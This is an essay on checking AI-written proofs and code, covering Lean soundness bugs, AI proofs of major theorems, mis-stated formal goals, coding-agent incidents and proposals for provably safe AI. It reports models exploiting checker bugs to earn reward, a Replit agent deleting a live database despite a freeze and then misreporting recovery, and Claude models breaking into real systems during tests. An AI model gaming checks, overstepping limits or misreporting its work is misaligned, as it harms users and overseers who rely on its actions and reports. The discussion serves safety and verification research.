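A second checker reduces the risk from honest mistakes by a factor of a million, but it reduces the risk from the attacker of unknown strength only from 50% to 41%. With ten checkers, the risk from that attacker is still about one in six.

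The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that an attacker who has found a bug in every checker can always exploit all the bugs in one proof. The Collatz proof needed an expression that fitted both bugs at once, and fitting ten would be much harder. Defenders also need only one checker to reject the proof, and they can start looking for the bug where the checkers disagree. On the other hand, the table leaves out bugs that several checkers share, and a single bug of that kind defeats all the checkers that share it.

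### A wager on the next false proof

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and they need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be in Lean or in the statement being proved.

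Both expect models to find and exploit more soundness bugs. Max thinks some of the exploits will also get past reviewers. AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such training regularly produces models that cheat. He notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it isn't clear whether its researchers found them all deliberately or some came from models cheating during training. If he is right, a model can become an attacker without a hostile aim. Tan's model had none when it learned to exploit weak specifications, and exploiting a kernel bug earns the same reward.

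Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, thinks the exploits will be hard to hide. Comparator's exported file contains the whole proof and can't run anything, so an expert can safely load it and examine every part in many ways. An exploit that fools the kernel usually looks odd when examined another way. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He worries more about very long proofs, because a small exploit is easy to find in a short proof but not in one with 100 million lines.

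The wager concerns famous results, which experts examine closely. Nobody will spend 48 hours on a proof that a refund program is correct, so a company that uses such proofs depends entirely on the checkers.

Both want more work on kernels that come with proofs of their own correctness, which Carneiro also recommends. Lean4Lean is meant to become one, and its proof is in progress. The proof needs a specification of what the kernel should accept, but Thomas says that Lean's logic still lacks a complete one, so in practice the kernel's behaviour defines the logic. The arena includes 30 test cases for which it sets no right answer, although nobody knows of a way to exploit them. Carneiro's earlier description of the logic, worked out on paper, had an error in a technical step. He had another route to the main result, that the logic is consistent, but several properties he needs to verify the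 kernel became conjectures again.

Another option is to give the kernel less to do. Breitner has started a project that translates Lean's most complicated definitions into simpler ones, which a simpler checker could then confirm.

### What a record of use is worth against a searcher

People trust ordinary software partly because it has a long record of use, and much of this evidence carries over to AI-written proofs. The kernels of proof assistants have been rejecting people's mistakes for decades. A model that honestly tries to prove a theorem is likely to make similar mistakes, so the record is good evidence that the kernel will catch them.

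But a record of ordinary use covers only inputs that people had a reason to try. The Therac-25 at Tyler seemed safe until an operator edited an entry quickly enough. Honest mathematicians had no reason to write the strange definitions behind the soundness bugs of 2026, so years of their work revealed little about how kernels would handle them. A model that gains from any accepted proof has an incentive to try such cases.

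A record of failed attacks is better evidence, and verified software now has one, from the processor-years spent on CompCert to the 105 million runs on lean-zip. But such a record is only as strong as the attackers. The search with Claude Opus 4.6 in March found nothing in Lean's kernel, but other people working with AI found two soundness bugs there in July. The record therefore loses value whenever a much stronger model appears. It also loses value when developers add features, as they did between Lean 3 and Lean 4.

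Repairs to checkers have lasting value. The arena's 97 invalid proofs are available to anyone who writes a new checker, and friendly searches with strong models can add to them far faster than ordinary use did. But repairs protect only the users who install them. The only version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz proof was a week out of date.

The shop can avoid most of this problem because its refund rules don't need a proof assistant. A checker that compares an amount, a card, an order number and a date with the shop's records could be a page of code with no complicated definitions to exploit. An engineer can read all of it and test every rule at its boundary values, so its safety depends much less on what earlier users happened to try.

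## Experience in use: machine-checked mathematics and coding agents

By late 2026, people had much experience with two different uses of AI-written artifacts. Mathematicians used models to write enormous proofs, which have no effect until somebody relies on them. Programmers used agents that wrote commands and ran them immediately, sometimes on live systems.

### Seventeen million lines for one statement

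On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which its value is 0), which are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof after checking four things (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

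1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. The community wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
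4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he wrote con-leche after the summer's kernel faults and had only just finished it. An attacker could make such a checker accept a false proof only by exploiting a fault in the compiler, the hardware or the assumptions of the checker's own proof.

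Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the library has 175,187 files and that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

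Older versions of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland had Claude Code run his checks, although Claude had helped write the proof. He published the files, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run without any AI.

A proof written for people takes much longer to check than one written in Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. By the time Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* appeared, checkers had accepted all 17 million lines of the Lean proof, but mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft.

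### What people still had to read

Nobody had to read those 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true. They had to read Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which in ordinary notation is:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis excludes −2, −4, −6, and so on because they are long-known zeros of the zeta function. The Lean definition also excludes 1, where zeta has no value, because Lean gives every function a value everywhere. A careful reader would also check how Mathlib defines zeta. This takes little reading, and experts had done it before there was any proof to check.

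A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had followed the same pattern in August. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. The published version runs to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Lean and nanoda accepted it, and comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement.

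According to the companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean for the project, the statement of the goal. The agents wrote everything else, including the statements of 29,511 intermediate theorems. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. These checks saved work, but the correctness of the final result didn't depend on them, because a false or unhelpful intermediate statement would only have left the final theorem unproved. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so a badly chosen definition in the agents' work can't change its meaning.

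Some theorems are harder to state. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and he thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it.

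His argument is partly convincing. The list is supposed to be complete, so a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. But a completed proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

Checking a proof can also require a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

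### The right name on the wrong statement

Buzzard uses a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* to show how easily a formal statement goes wrong. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and cannot be proved. As with program specifications, an error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed and nothing will look wrong.

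The mathematician Paul Erdős asked a question about the powers of a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, those of 4 begin 1, 4, 16, and those of 7 begin 1, 7, 49. Erdős asked whether every large enough number is a sum of entries from these lists, each used at most once, provided that the starting numbers aren't too sparse. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved in Lean that the answer is yes.

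The original version of the question, in a 1996 paper, leaves out the 1s. If they are included, the combined list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. Brown's criterion, a known result, then implies that every whole number is a sum of entries. Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. No entries add up to 5 or 6, and it is much harder to show that such gaps eventually stop.

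Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. Erdős posed the easier version in two obscure problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculates that he may have miswritten the harder one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who likewise attributes the easier version to a hypothesis that Erdős left out. The Lean statement contained an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof never used it. Aristotle therefore solved a problem that Erdős had published, but not the one in the 1996 paper. No proof checker could have compared that paper's problem with the Lean statement.

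The Erdős statement came from a collection of more than 7,500 formal statements that Google DeepMind publishes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, counts 291 unfaithful statements that contributors have repaired:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The formal version left out or changed part of the problem | 140 |
| Its writer overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 |
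| Misplaced brackets and similar slips | 9 |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 |
| The source misreported the problem | 15 |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

One definition, since repaired, was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those above its highest power are 0, so the coefficients of *x* + 1 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been true because there were none. The fault resembles the one in the refund rules that apply only to orders both under and over 30 days old.

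Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition to the collection. Even so, an audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that did not faithfully express the intended problem. Seven differed only slightly and were no easier, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one might seem to settle more than it did. These proportions are reassuring, though a prover that tries many statements will tend to succeed on the weak ones first.

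Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper isn't meant to prove the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that a machine has checked the main theorem.

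The best protection is a statement someone else wrote before the proof existed. Rute (2025) points out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that comparator needs a trusted party to write the main statement. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, in September 2026, its Lean proof used the statement already in DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes. A shop can do the same by having its staff write the refund rules before a model writes the program.

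### A correct proof that nobody can follow

A reader who doesn't understand a proof can still use its result. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis held. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, it is enough to run the test with every base up to 2(ln *n*)². For a number *n* with 100 digits, that is about 106,000 bases. Alpöge's library also proves the generalised form that this requires, so the test is now certain to be right, and a programmer can rely on it without understanding a line of the proof. (Mathematicians have had a slower test that needs no such assumption since 2002.)

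A machine-checked proof also establishes who proved a theorem first. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp, to announce a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet finished checking it.

A proof in this form doesn't explain why the theorem is true or suggest what else the method might prove. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted that no human fully understands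 the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Understanding matters most when the theorem was never in doubt. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. In February, a team of mathematicians was already formalising results on packing spheres in higher dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written proof of them. The team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again, so they threw it away, though they still used AI for the new version.

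Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value. Yet Buzzard, one of the group of seven, had told Anthropic when it announced the proof that AI-written formal proofs were now robust enough to build on. Both views may be right. Claude's agents built thousands of theorems on top of one another, but mathematicians who want to extend the work need definitions and lemmas that suit their own purposes.

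Avigad and colleagues think the formal proof mattered more for Navier–Stokes, where the answer had been unknown. The prose version was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the solution was correct. However, they report that mathematicians were angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and whom it had credited. They also warn that concentrating on correctness can discourage people from trying to understand. They praise other AI results, including Anthropic's earlier work on the zeros of the zeta function, because mathematicians could learn from and build on them.

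A company that runs a verified refund program is more like the user of Miller's test. It mostly needs the program to be right and doesn't have to read the proof. But when the company changes its refund rules, somebody has to adapt the program and its proof. If nobody can understand them, a model may have to write both again. The new proof will be as reliable as the old one if people have stated the new rules correctly.

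### When running the code is the act

Even mathematicians had to be careful about running code a model had written. Buzzard put the Fermat code in a sandbox before compiling it, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. The final checks on the Riemann proof used an exported file that can't execute code. Coding agents have no equivalent step, because a program is useful only if it runs.

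In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

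The agent's command was an artifact that anyone could have read before it ran, and the database executed it exactly. This didn't protect Lemkin, because no person or tool examined the command first. He had supplied a kind of frame condition, that nothing should change, but only as a sentence in the model's instructions. The database engine had no record of that condition and would have run the same command from anyone with the same password. Summer Yue's email agent failed in much the same way when it deleted messages after she had told it to wait for approval.

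Repeatability helped the owners of faulty Pentiums, but it is of little use here because a deletion does its damage the first time. The owner then needs a backup to recover the data. Replit's separate databases would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did, because its commands would have reached only test data.

Anthropic described a more serious failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Over the preceding weeks it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and given too little weight to signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide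 what they had done.

The models misunderstood their environment because the description they had of it left out the real internet. A model with better judgement might have noticed and stopped, and Anthropic has good reason to train for that, but safety should not have depended on it. If the network had been closed, the description would have been true, and the same reckless commands would have reached only simulated machines. The testers could also have checked that the network was closed before running any model, by having an ordinary program try to reach an outside address.

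In both cases the agents wrote text that ordinary software then ran, and that alone added no safety. The operators could have checked each command or limited what it could do, but they had not. When code runs immediately with wide authority and no check on its effects, the result is the same as if the model had acted directly.

### How much AI-written code gets checked

In January 2026 Sonar, which sells code-review tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. Only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before adding it to a project, although 96% did not fully trust it to work correctly. The developers were reporting their own habits, and checking can mean anything from a glance to a full set of tests, so the share of code that gets a thorough review is probably lower.

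Formal verification is rarer still, and companies reserve it mostly for places where mistakes are expensive. One example is Microsoft's SymCrypt, parts of which now come with Lean proofs. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions two others. Engineers use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, and researchers in France have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Like the refund example, the benefits software applies written rules about money to individual cases. It has an advantage over most business software because legislators have already written the rules down, though not in a form that a machine can check.

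Amazon's cloud service made checking routine by choosing a question that is the same for every customer. Customers write access policies, short texts that determine who may read or change their data. Mistakes are easy to make because one line can grant access that another was supposed to restrict. A tool called Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula, and an automatic solver determines whether the policy would allow any possible request from the general public. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), by Neha Rungta of Amazon, reported that the company's solvers were answering about a billion such questions daily.

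Suppose the shop keeps its customers' records in Amazon's storage, and a model writes a policy that lets anyone read them from the office network. A test from a few outside addresses would cover only those addresses, whereas the solver checks all of them. The shop doesn't need to write a specification, because almost nobody wants strangers to read their customer records. The check works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the policy. But it checks only whether strangers can read the records, so a policy that gives every employee access to records that only two of them should see would pass.

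### What incident reports cannot show

We can't tell from the Replit deletion or Anthropic's four cases how often coding agents do damage. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many runs went well, and people don't write incident reports about those. Two companies could publish identical reports of ten deleted databases even if one company's agents had run 1,000 times and the other's 10 million times. The failure rate would be 1% at the first company and one in a million at the second.

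The reports also leave out damage that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet. People notice a deleted database, but if an agent slightly changes a shop's refund calculation, the shop may lose more money over a year without anyone connecting the loss to the agent. But newspapers favour dramatic cases, which can make agents seem more dangerous than they are. We can't tell from the reports which of these opposing biases is larger.

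The record in mathematics has gaps as well. Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof within a day because it was famous. But Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet run the tests he recommends on many of the papers in OpenAI's release, though he had no reason to think that any would fail. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, but he would not know of attempts that nobody detected. Rute's discussion includes one borderline case from 2025, in which users found that some published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid. The proofs relied on a bug that made Lean accept an unfinished proof without warning, and listing the axioms they used would have revealed this.

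Although it is a single incident, Lemkin's case shows that an instruction in a prompt can fail to stop a command from running. A company doesn't need to know how often this happens before taking away an agent's access to the live database.

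## The dispute over how far the approach can reach

Most artifacts that people check today take effect inside a computer or through a narrow channel such as a payment service. Some researchers want to extend the same kind of check to power grids and laboratories, and eventually to everything a powerful AI does. Others think the method will fail long before that. No experiment has settled the dispute, which depends on how much of the world people can describe precisely and how exactly they can say what they want.

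### Proof as a condition for acting

The most ambitious proposal comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to prove that its code and actions respect limits people have set. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

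This extends Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from packet filters to machines. A "provable contract", in their terms, is secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before a device acts. Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The attack would have to get past several independent checks:

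- The design software would release only molecules with a proof that they are safe for humans.
- The chips in data centres would run only programs certified as safe.
- DNA synthesis machines and drones would each demand a proof before operating.

If someone tried to open one of these devices, sensors would detect it and the device would erase its cryptographic keys.

Some checks are far harder to specify than others. Tegmark and Omohundro also want computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials, and they are right that this requirement is fairly easy to write down. But requiring a molecule to be "safe for humans" covers everything it might do in any human body, and nobody knows how to state that formally.

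"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for the "only" in its subtitle. Under the theorem, any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If the axioms describe it completely and no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of inputs must lead to an unsafe state, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it.

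The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this, because a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A device with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof that went through them one by one could never be finished, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a shorter one exists. An attacker has to search the same space, so a flaw may exist that nobody ever finds. The argument is more convincing as a reminder that how much failed attacks show about a system's security depends on how capable the attackers were.

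### Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes a broader framework. The framework requires three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows how far the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

This has the same form as the guarantee for packet filters, except that the world model may have to describe traffic or patients as well as a processor, and the verifier may prove only that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The framework also doesn't depend on how the AI works. A neural network that nobody understands can qualify if the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, expect that the systems people finally deploy will mostly not be neural networks.

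Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component. Verifiers start at level 0, which gives no guarantee, and move up through various kinds of testing. Level 9 is a proved limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read. Specifications range from none at all to an account of everything humans might want in every context. World models include trained simulators that nobody can inspect, models that experts have audited, and models derived from the laws of physics. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another.

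A formula in their paper shows how quickly errors in a world model can weaken a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe for *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If a controller makes one decision per second and ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a 91.7% probability of safety over a day (86,400 decisions). Over a year, the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The proof then no longer rules out harm, though harm may still be unlikely because many modelling errors are harmless. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety over a year would require ε to be below about 3 in 10 billion.

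Someone has to estimate ε from observation. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, confirming such a small ε this way would take 10 billion seconds, or about 317 years. Engineers can do much better by building wide safety margins into the model, so that it stays correct even when their measurements are somewhat off. But the proof doesn't establish how wide the margins should be.

### What ARIA set out to show, and what it is testing now

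The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, designed by David Dalrymple, began in mid-2024. The programme was meant to show that AI could run important physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications. One Oxford team was studying how learned controllers could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

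The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. The £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects would run to their scheduled end. It also says that rapid progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

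Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend its tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For subjects such as the climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof would then show that a model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself, but not that its forecasts are right.

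ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and reports no failed proofs, so the change is not evidence that the method fails on physical systems. But it removes one of the best chances of a large-scale test. A verified firewall, the demonstration Dalrymple favoured in 2025, would be useful but would do little to settle the dispute, because most critics already accept that formal verification works for software.

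### Whether people know enough about the world

A proof applies only to a formal description of the world, and critics doubt that anyone can formally describe enough of it. Engineers have rules for springs and circuits, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a cell, a brain or a crowd. Even with such rules, a prediction would also need data about the starting conditions. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

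Possible changes in physical theory are the least of these difficulties. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would still be relevant after the next revision of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They concede in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

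The defenders' better reply is that a proof doesn't have to predict everything. Take a weight on an ideal spring. If *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point, the energy

E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. Neither term can be negative, so ½*kx*² is at most E, and *x* can never exceed √(2E/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point forever. Nobody has to simulate its path. However, the proof depends on finding a quantity that stays fixed or can only fall, and nobody has found one that settles whether a drug is safe.

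Defenders can also try to prove something easier. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could prove that a machine always checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

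They suggest not predicting human behaviour. Instead, the world model gives a range of things a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. Suppose a self-driving car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop, which is 15 metres at 36 km/h. If the model assumes that a pedestrian may step out at any moment, but never less than 15 metres ahead, the car is safe at that speed without predicting what the pedestrian will do. On a narrow street where someone could step out 2 metres ahead, the same rule limits the car to about 9 km/h. Allowing for a wider range of human behaviour therefore restricts what the system can do.

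Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That inference seems hasty, because the AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a defender's model has to be accurate enough to rule out every such plan.

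Even if a model is accurate, the physical device may not be the one it describes. A buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the proof that came with it, but cannot check whether the factory built the circuits the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Tamper-detecting sensors help after a device leaves the factory, provided the manufacturer was honest.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

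Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it. One of his objections is that even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers sometimes simplify the problem by ignoring how computers round numbers, but he says this makes their conclusions irrelevant.

That would be decisive if safety required a proof about the language model itself. The designs in the previous sections avoid this by checking what the model writes. A learned controller for a machine is harder to check because it acts continuously and doesn't produce a finished artifact. Ammann's plan for such cases is to have AI search for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like the spring's energy that shows the controlled machine will stay stable. Finding one may be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

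He objects mainly to the framework's central idea, proving that an AI is safe relative to a world model, because a company that did this would still have to convince everyone that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

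Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the task. Moving a problem is worthwhile if it makes the problem easier to inspect. An engineer can measure how much current a cable carries before it overheats, so it helps to rely on a limit on the current instead of trusting the controller. A doctor who receives advice from an AI gains nothing from a proof based on a model of the human body if the model is harder to judge than the advice.

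Cryptographers have used security proofs for decades and still sometimes find that a proof relied on the wrong definition of "secure". The computer engineer Wei Dai used this history to argue that a proof of AI safety could fail in the same way. Karnofsky (2012) quotes his comment with approval in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

### From tool to agent

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to an institute that worked on the safety of autonomous AI. He thought it had overlooked a simpler option, which was to build AI that gives advice and doesn't act. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. He described tools and agents as programs with the same first step:

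1. Calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data.
2. If the program is a tool, explain that action and its likely results to the user. If it is an agent, carry the action out.

A programmer who can separate these steps can choose the safer version of the second step. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default because practically all existing software could work that way.

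Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that getting a tool to explain its output is a hard problem. If a tool announces that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way of confirming it, so their approval adds little safety. He also repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool, which only gives advice, replies that death is certain and near because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

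A certificate answers Yudkowsky's first point wherever a specification exists. Nobody would have to follow a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis to rely on the result. But a certificate would not catch the error in the patient's case, because the request itself was wrong and a checker could only confirm that the tool's reply meets the request as stated.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking a person, which would take time and often add little. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will also tend to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to look up, compute and try next can learn more than one that waits for instructions. Coding agents support his argument, since a model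 that can run its program and read the errors finds mistakes it would otherwise miss.

According to Hatfield-Dodds, a trivial loop can turn a tool into an agent. Someone asks the tool which robot command would best serve a goal. A short program sends the command to the robot, reports the result to the tool and asks again. The person who released the tool may have had no part in this.

The objection shows that the robot or the payment service has to make the check itself, so that a loop can't get around it. A check on a model's text does nothing once someone connects the text to a robot. But checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful combination. For example, an agent in the shop could copy the customer list into an empty folder and then make that folder public. Either step could be acceptable alone, so a checker has to keep track of what is in the folder, much as CaMeL's labels track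 where data came from.

Other people's robots may not be checked at all. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want global standards that stop powerful hardware from running code without a proof, citing a Meta language model whose weights leaked within a week of its release to researchers. Such standards would need the kind of international agreement that Ammann now considers less likely. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a programmer who builds a dangerous agent to gain power will ignore theories of safe AI, and that preventing this requires security measures. So the method protects against careless or hostile builders only if they are forced to use it.

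### Whether verified code can compete

Even users willing to adopt verified software may reject it if it performs worse. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that programs with explicit rules will ever outperform learned systems at the tasks learned systems do best. If he is right, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to make the networks safe.

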